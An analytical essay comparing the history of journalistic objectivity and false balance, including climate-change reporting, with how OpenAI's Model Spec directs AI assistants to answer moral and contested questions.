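# Journalistic objectivity and false balance as a precedent for how AI assistants answer moral questions

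## Objectivity in the newsroom and the document that guides ChatGPT

Journalistic objectivity is the professional norm that reporters should check what they print, keep their own opinions out of it and give the leading sides of a dispute a fair hearing. American journalists adopted it as an explicit rule in the 1920s, and it is still stronger in the United States than in continental Europe. The Model Spec describes how OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, wants its models to behave. OpenAI first published it in May 2024 and last revised it on 29 October 2026.

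Newspapers and AI assistants both reach many people who disagree with one another, and whoever sets the rules for either has to choose, question by question, between laying out the positions and giving an answer. Newspaper editors have been making that choice, and drawing criticism for it from both directions, for about a hundred years. OpenAI does not draw this comparison. In the 2025 text of the Spec, the company named scientific objectivity and deliberative discourse as its models, but not journalism.

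### How a habit became a rule

Reporters can write neutrally for years without anyone thinking they ought to. Schudson (2001), in *The objectivity norm in American journalism*, based a history of the profession on this distinction between common practice and duty. Most people like ice cream, he notes, but nobody thinks that a person who dislikes it has failed in a duty. So a historian who explains why news writing became less partisan still has to explain why journalists came to regard partisan news writing as wrong.

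Printers talked about fairness long before objectivity became a rule. Benjamin Franklin, defending the printing trade in 1731, wrote that when people differ "both Sides ought equally to have the Advantage of being heard by the Publick". Franklin was a businessman explaining why printers cheerfully served every writer who paid, and Schudson sees such talk as a way to avoid responsibility for what appeared in the paper. Printers gave up neutrality during the conflict with Britain, when they found it more troublesome than taking sides. For most of the next century American papers were party papers. As late as the 1890s, a standard Republican paper would describe Republican rallies as "monster meetings" and often leave out Democratic ones, while Democratic papers did the reverse.

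Historians have often credited the telegraph and the profit motive with ending partisan reporting. On this account, telegrams were expensive, so correspondents wrote tersely; wire services sold to papers of every party, so their writers left opinion out; and publishers wanted readers from both parties. Schudson doubts both explanations. The best figures supporting the telegraph explanation come from Donald Shaw's study of Wisconsin newspapers, which found that biased campaign coverage fell sharply between 1880 and 1884, as the share of wire stories rose from 47 to 89 per cent. But between 1852 and 1880 that share had risen from zero to 47 per cent, and measured bias had increased slightly. The 1884 election was also unusual, because several prominent Republican papers abandoned their party's candidate. The profit explanation is doubtful because daily readership grew from 3.5 million in 1880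 to 33 million in 1920, enough to make almost any style profitable, and the circulation leaders of the period, William Randolph Hearst's and Joseph Pulitzer's papers, were stridently partisan.

Schudson's own explanation starts with the position of journalists after the First World War. They had become a distinct occupation with their own clubs and techniques, such as the interview, and felt more loyalty to one another than to a party. They also faced pressure from publicists, because government and business had learned from the war how to place favourable news. By 1920 one critic of the press put the number of "bureaus of propaganda" in Washington at nearly a thousand. Journalists also circulated figures suggesting that press agents had inspired at least half the stories in *The New York Times*. Reporters wanted to set themselves apart from publicists, and science had the prestige they needed.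 Editors also wanted a written standard to keep junior reporters in check as newsrooms grew. The American Society of Newspaper Editors, founded in 1922–23, adopted a code at its first convention under which news reports should be "free from opinion or bias of any kind". The word "objectivity" came later than the idea; Leon Nelson Flint's *The Conscience of a Newspaper* (1925) includes codes from 19 news organisations, and neither "objective" nor "objectivity" appears in any of them.

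The evidence is firmer on when American journalists adopted objectivity as a norm than on why they chose it over another that might have served their pride and their editors' convenience equally well. Schudson tentatively points to the hostility to parties that reformers had spread through American politics. Still, the history shows that the norm was useful to people for reasons that had little to do with whether it made the news more accurate. In the 1930s, for example, publishers used it against the reporters' union, asking how a member of the Newspaper Guild could be objective.

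Walter Lippmann, a journalist and co-founder of *The New Republic*, argued for objectivity on grounds of accuracy in *Liberty and the News* (1920). He thought that people who get all their news second hand respond to opinions because they can't reach the facts. He considered the old liberal remedy of letting every opinion compete inadequate, because a true opinion has no advantage over a false one while the facts behind it are unknown. He proposed shifting attention from the opinions to the evidence behind them. People in a diverse society would still want different things, but they could agree on how to find things out, an idea summed up in a phrase Schudson quotes, "unity of method, rather than of aim".

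Lippmann wanted reporters to acquire the habits of scientists. They should give a statement no more credence than it deserves, know how much of an event they saw for themselves, and use words exactly. Every article should include its documentation, and newspapers should label items supplied by press bureaus. Because no reporter can study a whole government department, independent institutes should compile records for reporters to use. Objectivity in this sense is a method of checking claims by procedures that others can repeat, whatever the reporter believes. Lippmann insisted that reporters serve no cause while at work, however good the cause, but he did not think that hearing both parties was enough, because someone who learns about the Democrats from Republican papers and about the Republicans from Democratic ones has not checked either partisan account.

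According to The Arts Fuse's *Walter Lippmann and the Need for Reliable News*, people later came to understand objectivity as balance without regard for the facts, which is close to the opposite of what Lippmann had proposed.

### Four practices under one word

Part of the trouble is that "objectivity" covers at least four separate practices. Verification is Lippmann's method. Detachment is objectivity as a stance, writing without expressing one's own view. Balance means giving the main sides of a dispute a comparable hearing. Attribution means tying each opinion or disputed claim to a named source.

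A news report can meet the standards of detachment, balance and attribution but fail on verification, as an invented example shows. The council of a town called Riverton votes to close the public swimming pool. The local paper reports that Mayor Ellen Marsh said the pool lost $400,000 last year, and that Councillor Tom Reyes, who voted against closure, said it broke even. The reporter has expressed no view, given each side a sentence and named both speakers. But the town's audited accounts are public, and they show a loss of $390,000. The reporter could have checked them in twenty minutes and found that Marsh was nearly right and Reyes was wrong. Without that check, the paper's readers will suppose that the size of the loss is a matter of opinion.

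Suppose instead that the reporter reads the accounts, prints the figure, and adds that the council has done something shameful to the town's children. The reporter has verified the facts but is no longer detached. Or suppose the reporter prints the figure in neutral prose and quotes Marsh at length but never calls Reyes, who would have admitted the mistake and argued that a pool is worth $390,000 a year to a town with nowhere else to swim. That story is unfair to Reyes, even though every statement in it is true and has a source.

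Reyes's better argument also shows the limits of verification. A reporter can establish from the accounts how much the pool lost, but not whether the town ought to bear the loss. Being excellent at checking facts doesn't make a reporter better placed than any other resident to answer that second question.

The original item, which leaves the loss unchecked, also appeals to its writer because it is safe. In *Objectivity as Strategic Ritual*, Tuchman (1972) examined what newspapermen meant when they called their work objective. They believed that claiming objectivity eased the constant pressures of the job, including deadlines, possible libel suits and the reprimands they expected from superiors. To defend the claim on a story's content, or on the paper's relations with other organisations, a newsman could only appeal to his own news judgement, which a critic could reject. On form, he could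 point to the procedures he had followed, such as quoting other people and offering no opinion of his own. Tuchman therefore suggests that objectivity can work as a "strategic ritual" that protects newspapermen from the risks of their trade.

The Riverton reporter has this protection. If Reyes or Marsh complains, the paper can answer that it printed what each of them said. Had the reporter written that Reyes was wrong, the editor would have had to defend a reading of the accounts, possibly to a lawyer. Quoting both sides can still be honest. A reporter who cannot check a claim before the deadline may have nothing more candid to offer than both versions with names attached. But two opposing quotations are poor evidence that anyone at the paper judged the question to be open, since the reporter may have been short of time or nervous.

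### The Model Spec and who can change it

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which announced the October 2026 version, calls the Spec "our public description of how we want our models to behave". The current text groups its guidance under five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It is written mainly for people. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that a published target lets outsiders tell whether a model's behaviour is a mistake or what the company intended.

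OpenAI writes the Spec itself. Anyone at the company may propose a change, dozens of people have contributed text, and a group from different departments approves the final wording. The company takes public comments and has made changes in response. It also revises the Spec quickly. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record an update on 18 August, partly about how a model should handle false or unsupported premises, and the reorganised version followed ten weeks later.

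The models do not fully follow the Spec. OpenAI usually aims to write it up to three months ahead of what the models do, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, quotes the company's admission in October that they "do not yet fully reflect" the text. OpenAI gave several reasons in its March account. Training can lag behind a new version or accidentally teach a wrong behaviour, and it can never cover every situation. A model can also produce the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in a new situation. The Spec is therefore good evidence of what OpenAI wants but much weaker evidence of how ChatGPT will reply. Similarly, the editors' code of the 1920s may not describe what newspapers of that decade printed.

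The Spec's chain of command ranks the instructions a model receives from different sources. OpenAI sets the boundaries. Developers, the companies and programmers who build products on OpenAI's models, direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by OpenAI and the developer. Each rule in the Spec and each instruction has an authority level, which determines who can set it aside and how.

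The top of the hierarchy consists of hard rules, at what OpenAI calls root or system level, which no user or developer can override. One of these rules applies to requests for help with making a bomb. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the October text with the previous version in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the hierarchy fundamentally unchanged, with the Spec still the only source of root-level instructions.

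Most of the rest consists of defaults, behaviours that the Spec prescribes unless a user or developer asks for something else. An implicit cue is enough to override guidelines, which cover matters such as tone, so a user who writes casually may get a casual reply without asking for one. User-level defaults, which include objectivity and truthfulness, change only on explicit instruction. OpenAI explains that people rely on these defaults, so they should not "quietly drift based on vibes".

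Riverton's pool shows roughly how the scheme works. If a resident asks ChatGPT whether the town should close the pool, it should by default give the considerations on each side and state the loss as it appears in the accounts. If the resident then asks for the most persuasive possible speech in favour of closure, the model can write one. A developer who sells debating practice can instruct it to argue for the pool in every conversation. But if the resident has only spent ten minutes grumbling about local taxes, the model should not lean towards closure to please them. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that, under the October version, users and developers can ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not infer that wish from a guess about what they want to hear.

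OpenAI has also promised that in its own products, including ChatGPT, it will never use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity. A system message is a set of standing instructions that a product's operator gives the model, separately from what the user types. Mowshowitz reports that the section containing this promise did not change in October.

Tuchman's point about blame applies to OpenAI to some extent. In the October 2025 edition of the Spec, one of the three goals OpenAI (2025) listed was to keep its "license to operate" by protecting itself from legal and reputational harm. OpenAI does not connect that goal with even-handed answers, which it justifies with other reasons, such as trust. The newspapermen also had reasons besides avoiding blame. But an assistant that declines to take sides gives fewer customers and politicians a grievance against the company, whether or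 not the question is really open.

### Which questions get two sides

No newspaper gives two sides to everything. Schudson observes that American sports reporters openly favour the home team, and their editors expect them to. OpenAI wants its models to take no stance on most moral questions but to answer some plainly. Newspapers and OpenAI therefore both have to decide which questions are contested and which are settled. The journalist or assistant reports the positions on a contested question without taking one, and answers a settled question directly. Riverton's editor has to make this decision both for how much the pool loses and for whether the town should keep covering the loss.

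Written rules help least at the border between the groups. Mowshowitz's main new criticism of the October Spec is that many of its added examples have overdetermined answers, so they don't show a model or a reader what OpenAI wants in a difficult case. The newsroom's four practices leave a similar gap. Before requiring a comparable hearing for each side, an editor must decide whether the dispute has sides that deserve one, and the rule of balance includes no guidance on how to decide.

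## How the OpenAI Model Spec treats moral questions

OpenAI faces the same decision for its models that Riverton's editor faces about the pool, and it has put its answer for moral questions in writing. The Model Spec of 27 October 2025 asked the assistant to take no stance on questions such as whether euthanasia should be legal, but to answer plainly where there is no real moral dispute, for example by saying that genocide and slavery are wrong. OpenAI reorganised the document a year later, and some of that wording is less certain than the rest to appear in the current version.

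### What survived the revision of October 2026

OpenAI retired most of its detailed guidance on style but kept what Newsroom America calls "stronger defaults", including the general default of approaching questions objectively. Le Monde Informatique's *OpenAI réorganise son Model Spec* (2026) also reports that this principle remains, and describes a new section on context that bears on moral questions. Under it, a model may use earlier conversations, memories and stated preferences to work out what a person wants. OpenAI wants the model to make these assumptions visible and easy to change, so that personalisation does not become a hidden way of steering people's choices. Suppose a hospice nurse has said in several chats that she opposes assisted dying. If she later asks whether it should be legal, the model can use what it remembers to skip the medical basics, but not to favour her side.

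Mowshowitz found no change in OpenAI's "red-line principles", its high-level commitments about how people may use its models. Under one of them, personalisation and adaptation to local markets in ChatGPT and OpenAI's other consumer products should never override a principle that ranks above a guideline, unless local law requires it. Objectivity ranks above a guideline, so OpenAI should not adjust ChatGPT's neutrality on taxes to suit the prevailing opinion in a particular country.

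The evidence is thinner for the specific clauses on moral questions. Newsroom America, Le Monde Informatique and Constantin all summarise the revision without mentioning them. Mowshowitz judged the old and new texts "philosophically and practically similar", which makes a reversal on genocide or euthanasia unlikely. But Mowshowitz also found many line edits and relocated passages, so the overall similarity doesn't establish that a particular sentence is still there. The October 2025 wording therefore shows what OpenAI wanted at that date and probably, in substance, what it wants now. OpenAI now calls the model "GPT", where the 2025 edition has "the assistant".

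### Three ways of answering

The 2025 rules on moral questions are in a chapter called "Seek the truth together", which opens by banning the assistant from steering users in pursuit of its own agenda. OpenAI says steering can include selective emphasis, omitting some viewpoints and refusing to discuss controversial topics. The next section, "Assume an objective point of view", has separate guidance for factual questions, matters of taste and moral questions. On a factual question, such as whether the Earth is flat, the assistant should emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support. On a matter of taste, such as anchovy ice cream, it should simply chat.

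For most moral questions, the Model Spec says the assistant should give context without taking a stance, including "laws, social norms, and varying cultural perspectives". OpenAI's example is whether euthanasia should be legal. A reply that follows this guidance could explain that some countries let doctors end the life of a dying patient who asks for it, that others prosecute them, that many religious bodies object, and that supporters appeal to a patient's right to decide. A reporter could check every sentence, because each describes what people permit or believe. The user would learn a good deal about the dispute, but not which side is right.

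OpenAI makes an exception for fundamental human rights violations, which the assistant should "clearly state" are wrong. Its examples are the questions of whether genocide is justified and whether slavery should be legal. The slavery question has the same form as the question about euthanasia, so the assistant has to recognise what kind of practice slavery is and can't rely on the user's phrasing to decide how to answer.

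Under this exception, OpenAI also asks the assistant to go beyond reporting and make a moral claim in its own voice. An assistant that said only that nearly everybody condemns genocide would be reporting a fact about opinion. The claim that genocide is wrong would hold even in a country where most people approved of a massacre. In newsroom terms, OpenAI gives up objectivity as a stance on these questions, and objectivity as a method of checking facts isn't enough to reach the moral judgment that replaces it.

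Under the Model Spec, the assistant should also answer straightforwardly, without "false neutrality or excessive qualifications", when a question has "no moral ambiguity or valid opposing perspective". This applies to trivial questions as well as grave ones. Even in these cases, the assistant should not offer "blanket condemnation" or try to persuade the user, though it may explain that a theory or practice has no factual support.

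That limit is hard to reconcile with the exception for genocide, since "genocide is wrong" is a blanket condemnation. Perhaps OpenAI meant the limit for practices that lack evidence, such as astrology. Or perhaps it wants the assistant to condemn genocide once and then not press the point. Either reading makes the text consistent, but the assistant would behave differently under each when a user argues back.

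When a topic has several perspectives, the assistant should describe the significant ones fairly, give the strongest arguments for each, and divide its attention among them according to their "level of acceptance and evidential support". A view can be widely accepted but poorly supported, or the reverse, and it is not obvious what would count as evidence for a moral view.

OpenAI concedes that the approach may be controversial because the assistant "may remain neutral on topics some consider morally wrong or offensive". A person who believes that euthanasia is murder doesn't regard it as an open question, and neither does a person who believes that forbidding it is cruel. Both will get an answer that treats it as open, and could fairly reply that the assistant has rejected their view that the question is settled.

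### The worked examples

OpenAI illustrates these rules with sample questions, and for most of them it gives an answer it wants and one it would count as a violation.

| Question | Answer OpenAI wants | Answer OpenAI rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to adopt a dog or buy from a breeder | Advantages and drawbacks of each | Adoption as the better choice, on ethical grounds |
| Whether to raise taxes on the wealthy | Arguments for and against, no verdict | None given |
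| Whether the assistant believes in affirmative action | No opinion, or an argument from each side | None, unless a developer has assigned a view |
| Whether it is all right to celebrate Independence Day | Yes | A qualified reply about the nation's failings |
| Whether tall people should get to play sports | Yes | A remark that the question is complex |
| Whether misgendering one person would be all right if it stopped a nuclear war | Yes | "No", or a remark that the question is complex |

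The model answer on taxes begins with the revenue that higher taxes can raise for health care, education and infrastructure, and the argument that richer people can afford to pay more. It then gives opponents' warnings that investment and growth will suffer and wealthy people will move their money abroad. It ends by describing the decision as a balance between revenue, economic impact and a society's values.

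Much of the disagreement in that answer is about cause and effect. Economists can study how much money a tax would raise and how much investment it would drive away, but the sample gives no figures and doesn't indicate which prediction has better support. It has the same weakness as the Riverton story that printed two accounts of the pool's losses. OpenAI's rule for factual questions would let the assistant give the evidence on revenue and investment and stay neutral only on what a fair tax would be. The sample is short, and perhaps OpenAI meant it to illustrate tone more than content. Still, a model trained on it would learn to attribute the economic claims to proponents and opponents without assessing them.

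OpenAI accepts two replies when a user asks about affirmative action. In one, the assistant says it has no opinion, offers to present several perspectives and asks why the user wants to know. In the other, it calls the topic complex and gives one argument on each side. The argument for is that the policy helps groups held back by historical inequality, and the argument against is that favouring people by group identity is itself discrimination. If an application's developer has told the assistant to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, however, the assistant should answer "No" and give an argument, and disclaiming an opinion would violate the Model Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know that a developer has set the view.

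The question about tall people needs no moral theory, because nobody disputes the answer. OpenAI uses it to rule out the habit of calling everything complex. The misgendering question is a harder test of the same habit, because the user demands a one-word answer and OpenAI acknowledges in the example's heading that the answer may offend some people. The stakes are so lopsided that saying "yes" commits the assistant to almost nothing about how people should treat one another in ordinary life. Somebody who thinks that certain acts are wrong whatever the consequences would have a principled reason to hesitate over dilemmas like this one, although few such people would count misgendering among those acts. OpenAI, though, is ruling out hedging for fear of giving offence, a motive close to the one Tuchman found behind some of the quotation marks in newspapers.

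A plain "yes" is less obviously right for Independence Day, because some Americans object to the celebration on the ground that the country denied freedom to many of its people when it declared independence. OpenAI rejects a reply that dwells on this objection, and explains that the approved answer respects personal choice. It treats a question about sex the same way in a neighbouring section. When a user asks whether it is all right to enjoy reading hardcore erotica with his wife, the assistant should tell him that it is perfectly okay as long as both are comfortable with it. Several large religious traditions, however, condemn pornography even within marriage.

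Both questions are moral ones, though OpenAI may regard them as matters of taste, like the ice cream. When a worried person asks "is it okay?", "yes" is a moral answer. It depends on the view that what consenting adults do in private is their own business. That view is popular and has good arguments behind it, but people have long disputed it. Whether buying a dog from a breeder wrongs the animals in shelters is also a moral question, but there OpenAI rejects an answer that ranks the two choices, because its moralistic tone might alienate people with valid reasons for wanting a breeder.

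Another sample concerns the jirga, a council of elders that settles disputes under customary law in parts of Afghanistan and Pakistan. The approved answer explains why communities value the jirga and mentions criticism that some rulings conflict with national law or international human rights standards. OpenAI rejects as judgmental an answer saying that modern courts should probably replace the jirga. The assistant attributes the human rights objection to critics here, whereas on slavery it applies human rights standards itself.

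OpenAI also considers users who won't accept neutrality. In its example, the user says the assistant must pick a side in an unnamed debate or the user will be punished. The assistant flips an imaginary coin and answers "yes", which gives the user a side without making a judgement. The rule introducing the example requires a reminder that the answer doesn't necessarily reflect the developer's point of view, but the sample answer doesn't include one.

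Users can explicitly ask the assistant to argue for a position. If asked to argue that Stalin was a good leader, for example, it should do so, citing industrialisation. The approved response also includes the caveat that these achievements were "not necessarily 'good' in a moral sense", since the regime was responsible for millions of deaths. So the assistant can state a moral reservation in its own voice while arguing a case on request.

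### Two words without a definition

The rule on straight answers depends on the word "valid", which OpenAI doesn't define. An opposing perspective might be valid because many people hold it or because good reasons support it. Many people hold the religious objection to erotica, so by the first test the assistant should not have answered with a simple "yes". The second test requires somebody to assess the moral arguments before the assistant can know whether to be neutral about them, and that assessment is most of what taking a position involves.

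OpenAI doesn't define "fundamental" either. The red-line principles name serious harms that nobody should ever use the models to bring about, including genocide, torture, forced labour, persecution and mass surveillance, but that list governs what people may do with a model, and OpenAI doesn't connect it to the clause on moral questions. The list would also work poorly as a definition, because governments and citizens argue in good faith about how much surveillance is too much, and OpenAI probably doesn't want the assistant to settle that argument in one sentence.

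A list of recognised human rights would not help much more. The 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights prohibits slavery and torture, but it also includes a right to periodic holidays with pay. In other disputes, both sides claim a right. Opponents of euthanasia invoke the right to life and supporters invoke a right to decide how one's life ends, so involving fundamental rights can't be enough to settle a question. OpenAI includes euthanasia among the questions on which the assistant takes no stance.

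The missing definition matters for questions such as whether child marriage should be legal. Human rights organisations condemn the practice, but many countries still permit some marriages under the age of 18. An assistant that followed the euthanasia example would describe the laws, customs and range of opinion, while one that followed the slavery example would answer that child marriage is wrong. Either reply is defensible under the 2025 text, but they would give users very different impressions of what the assistant regards as beyond dispute.

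OpenAI may have left the words undefined deliberately. A fixed list would go out of date, and a model that has learned from examples may handle a new case better than one that relies on a definition. But Mowshowitz's complaint about the examples added in 2026 applies to these older ones too, since genocide and tall athletes are both clear cases. The lack of definitions also matters more for OpenAI than it might for a competitor, because a company that governs its model by rules depends heavily on what the words in those rules mean. Mowshowitz describes the Spec's principles as rules of action, and contrasts them with Anthropic's document for its model Claude, which emphasizes character and virtue.

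### How the rules changed after 2024

The first draft of the Model Spec, which OpenAI presented in *Introducing the Model Spec* on 8 May 2024, had no separate treatment of moral questions. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec* lists its ten default behaviours, among them "Assume an objective point of view", "Don't try to change anyone's mind" and a default about encouraging fairness and discouraging hate. None of the ten was specifically about morality, and none treated a question about genocide differently from one about tax rates.

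OpenAI revised the Model Spec on 12 February 2025, putting more emphasis on what it called intellectual freedom. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists the objective point of view among this version's defaults, which users can change. It also lists a rule about presenting perspectives from anywhere on a spectrum of opinion and a guideline that no topic is off limits. OpenAI (2025) used politics as one example of why a model needs defaults. A model discussing politics has to reconcile a neutral stance with helping the user explore ideas freely, and its behaviour would be hard to predict if it worked this out afresh in every conversation. By October 2025 the Model Spec also included the entry on moral questions, with its exception for fundamental rights.

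OpenAI also changed its guidance on persuasion. In the 2024 edition, the assistant's default was not to try to change anyone's mind. The October 2025 edition keeps the default against unrequested persuasion, but a user can override it by asking. In one example, a user writes that taxes are bad and invites the assistant to change their mind, and the assistant should make the case for taxes. It now violates the spec if it replies that the user is entitled to an opinion and that it isn't there to convince anyone.

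OpenAI supports its guideline that no topic is off limits by arguing that refusing to discuss a polarising subject is itself an agenda, because it "implicitly endorses the status quo narrative". OpenAI applies this argument only to refusals, and doesn't consider whether discussing a subject at length and then declining to reach a conclusion might also favour the status quo.

### The charge of both-sidesism and OpenAI's reasons

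Critics objected to the neutral default as soon as the first draft appeared. Mowshowitz suspected that, under the draft, "popular opinion determines attention and truth". A reader of *On OpenAI's Model Spec* on the online forum LessWrong responded to that remark by calling OpenAI's approach well-intentioned but crude. The reader said human institutions are often "vaguely both sidesist" when they don't want to look biased, and that this is "not good enough for high stakes situations". Critics use "both-sidesism" to mean false balance, which is presenting two positions as comparably supported when they are not.

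The two complaints describe opposite mistakes. If attention follows popular opinion, an unpopular view gets little attention even when its arguments are good, while giving both sides a comparable hearing gives a badly supported view too much. An assistant could make either mistake, depending on the question, and a rule based on both acceptance and evidence could be used to partly excuse either one.

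The reader proposed that OpenAI aim for "good moral and political epistemology", meaning sound habits for forming moral and political beliefs. The model would separate the empirical claims in a dispute from the value judgements, and point out where the disagreement is really about values. Lippmann wanted something similar from reporters.

OpenAI has given several reasons for its approach, though not in reply to these critics. The 2025 text calls forming opinions "a core part of human autonomy and personal identity" and describes the purpose of an assistant as "to assist humanity, not to shape it". In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which announced the February 2025 version, the company also argues that because AI tools increasingly shape public debate, progress requires a free exchange of information and perspectives, and a model should answer sensitive questions thoughtfully without promoting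 an agenda.

These reasons count more clearly against an assistant that nags or manipulates than against one that answers a direct question. A person who asks a well-read friend about euthanasia and hears an honest opinion, with reasons, is still free to disagree, and may think more clearly with a definite view to argue against. Respect for autonomy also doesn't justify leaving a factual claim unexamined, since people who are forming their own opinion about a tax need to know what it would do.

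In its March 2026 account of the Spec, OpenAI also explained why it makes its models follow a chain of command instead of their own idea of what benefits humanity. If OpenAI trained models to obey only instructions it considered good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". That argument concerns which instructions a model obeys, but it also applies to the opinions a model expresses. Many people who are comfortable with OpenAI's views on slavery would not want the company to have an official position on abortion that ChatGPT repeats to everyone who asks.

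However, the argument can't justify complete neutrality, and OpenAI doesn't use it to. The company makes moral judgements when it decides that slavery is wrong, that it is fine for a couple to read erotica, and that euthanasia is open to debate. It can reasonably hope to make few such judgements and to make them where disagreement is rare. It could defend most of its list on that basis, though the erotica example would be among the harder ones.

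The October 2026 text develops the point about autonomy further. As Mowshowitz quotes it, a model that privately decides what someone really wants, or what society should choose, undermines human agency by "substituting its own judgment". The model can still raise relevant information and consequences that the user has overlooked, and help the user reflect, so long as it doesn't treat its own prediction of where the user will end up as the user's decision. On a moral question, this would allow a more useful answer than a list of positions. If a man whose father is ill asked about assisted dying, a model could ask whether he has considered how his father's wishes might change as the illness progresses, and still leave the conclusion to him. According to Constantin, OpenAI is asking the public where they disagree with the balance it has struck.

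None of this answers the objection about facts and values, which is the most practical of the criticisms. OpenAI's rule for factual questions already requires evidence, but the entry on moral questions doesn't tell the assistant to separate the factual and moral parts of a question, and the sample answer on taxes doesn't separate them. OpenAI could add that instruction without making the assistant any less neutral. It would not help with genocide, where what disagreement exists has little to do with facts, and it would not settle the central moral question about euthanasia. A critic can show false balance about a tax's revenue by producing the figures, but to show it on those moral questions, the critic would first have to explain what it means for one moral view to have better support than another.

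## False balance in climate reporting

False balance means presenting two positions as comparably supported when they are not. The best-known examples come from news about climate change. Researchers have counted newspaper articles on the subject going back to 1988, and psychologists have tested how paired quotations affect readers. Critics can also say what "supported" means in this case, because scientists study the climate professionally and have collected a large body of measurements.

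### What makes a balanced report false

Whether a report is falsely balanced depends partly on facts outside it. The Riverton paper created false balance when it paired two opposing claims about the pool's losses, because the town's accounts showed who was right. Without those accounts, pairing the same claims would have been ordinary balance, and probably the best the reporter could do.

False balance also differs from bias in the everyday sense of favouring a party. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (Menzner and Leidner, 2026) cites a 2018 poll in which 22 per cent of respondents thought the BBC leaned left and 18 per cent thought it leaned right. Left-wing and right-wing respondents who saw a bias mostly saw one against their own side. A reporter can produce false balance without leaning either way, for example by quoting climate sceptics at length to look fair while privately thinking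 they are wrong. *Balance as bias* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2004) therefore uses the term "informational bias" for distortion that comes from reporters' professional values and working routines, whatever their politics.

When a president denies that the climate is changing, the denial is news, and a newspaper can report it accurately while telling readers that it is wrong. The report is misleading if it leaves readers to treat the denial as one of two comparable accounts of the climate. *The epistemic dangers of journalistic balance*, a philosophical article, describes how editors and readers can misunderstand each other. An editor may quote a denier to show what the denier is like, assuming that readers already know the science. Readers who don't know it may reasonably conclude that the science is unsettled.

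### Four American newspapers, 1988 to 2002

Boykoff and Boykoff searched the *Los Angeles Times*, *The Wall Street Journal*, *The Washington Post* and *The New York Times* for news stories containing the phrase "global warming". They excluded editorials, opinion pieces and letters, found 3,543 articles and drew a sample of 636. If an article discussed the causes of warming or what to do about it, they coded how it treated those subjects. In a pilot test the two coders agreed 93 per cent of the time.

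| Subject | Treatment in the article | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Causes (340 articles) | Only the view that humans contribute to warming | 5.9% |
| | Both views, with the emphasis on the human contribution | 35.3% |
| | Both views, with roughly equal attention | 52.7% |
| | Both views, with the emphasis on doubt | 6.2% |
| Action (367 articles) | Mainly immediate or mandatory measures | 10.6% |
| | A balanced account of the options | 78.2% |
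| | Mainly cautious or voluntary measures | 11.2% |

Boykoff and Boykoff classed an article as balanced if it gave roughly equal attention to the view that people were contributing to warming and the view that natural fluctuations alone could explain it. They thought the articles closest to the science presented both views but emphasised the human contribution. A reporter could therefore quote a sceptic and still meet their standard, provided readers could tell which view had better support.

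An early objection came from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, which Boykoff and Boykoff had named as an industry lobby group. In *Journalistic Balancing Act?*, the institute accused them of making a case for censorship. But Boykoff and Boykoff criticised how much weight reporters gave the sceptics, and did not treat every appearance by one as a failure.

In 1988 and 1989 most stories emphasised the human contribution. Balanced accounts became the most common in 1990, and from then until 2002 newspaper coverage differed from the scientific consensus by a statistically significant margin every year. In 1995, for example, *The Washington Post* quoted Piers Corbyn, of a London weather-forecasting organisation, who said that by 2000 people would probably regard the man-made greenhouse theory as "the biggest scientific gaffe of the century".

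Boykoff and Boykoff judge the whole period by one standard. They took the consensus mainly from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses the research, and they note that the panel's confidence grew over these years. A balanced story in 1990 may therefore have been a fairer picture of what scientists knew than the same story would have been in 2001. Including the early stories in the 53 per cent figure is a little too harsh, but the criticism of the later coverage still holds.

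The figures on action are much weaker evidence of false balance. Boykoff and Boykoff argue that because scientists agreed on the need for immediate and mandatory measures, reporters misled readers by giving voluntary measures similar coverage. The Inkstain blog post *Boykoff Revisited* (2008) accepts that there was a problem with how journalists described the science, but objects that Boykoff and Boykoff confuse what the science says with what ought to be done.

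The objection is right. Boykoff and Boykoff support their claim with a 1990 declaration in which scientists urged countries to act immediately, and with the climate treaty that governments signed in 1992. The declaration includes a recommendation as well as findings, and the treaty is a political agreement. Physicists can establish that carbon dioxide warms the planet, but they have no special authority on how much a coal miner should give up for people who will be alive in 2100. Boykoff and Boykoff themselves quote the journalist Ross Gelbspan, who calls equal weight for both sides' best arguments "a fundamental check on biased reporting" when the issue is political or social. By that standard, many of the reporters behind that 78 per cent were doing their job.

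Still, reporters need to check some statements about policy. Whether a voluntary programme has cut emissions is a factual question, and a story that only sets the energy secretary's claim beside an environmentalist's denial could be falsely balanced on that point. OpenAI's sample answer on taxing the wealthy has the same defect.

### Why reporters kept finding a second side

A reporter who can't check a climate model before a deadline can still call someone who disagrees with it. Boykoff and Boykoff quote the researchers Sharon Dunwoody and Hans Peter Peters, who call balance "a surrogate for validity checks" and think that even trained science writers usually lack the time and expertise to check claims themselves. Quoting both sides also protects reporters from accusations of bias, as Tuchman found in newsrooms in the early 1970s.

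The government was often the second side in these stories. Newspapers cited scientists most in 1988, according to research that Boykoff and Boykoff summarise, but in 1989 and 1990 they cited officials more, and those officials often used the sceptics' findings. George H. W. Bush had promised during the 1988 campaign to fight "the greenhouse effect with the White House effect", but by 1990 his administration was arguing that the evidence was too unclear to justify strong measures. Serious newspapers had to report the president's position, and a reporter covering a real political dispute between Washington and other governments could easily use the same two-sided format in the paragraphs about science.

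Some opponents of climate action also worked to supply journalists with sceptical scientists. In 1998 somebody leaked a draft plan by an informal group from big oil companies, trade associations and conservative policy organisations. The group, which had met at the American Petroleum Institute's office in Washington, proposed to recruit scientists who shared the industry's views and train them in public relations. These scientists would help convince journalists and the public that the risk from climate change was too uncertain to justify action. The group budgeted $600,000 for media relations and planned to measure its success partly by the percentage of news articles that raised questions about climate science.

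The plan would have exploited a newsroom habit with little effort. If reporters always look for an opposing expert, an interest group needs only a few people with credentials who return calls promptly, even if it hasn't won over the scientific profession. Reporters will quote them in good faith, and to an editor the resulting story looks the same as one about a real scientific dispute.

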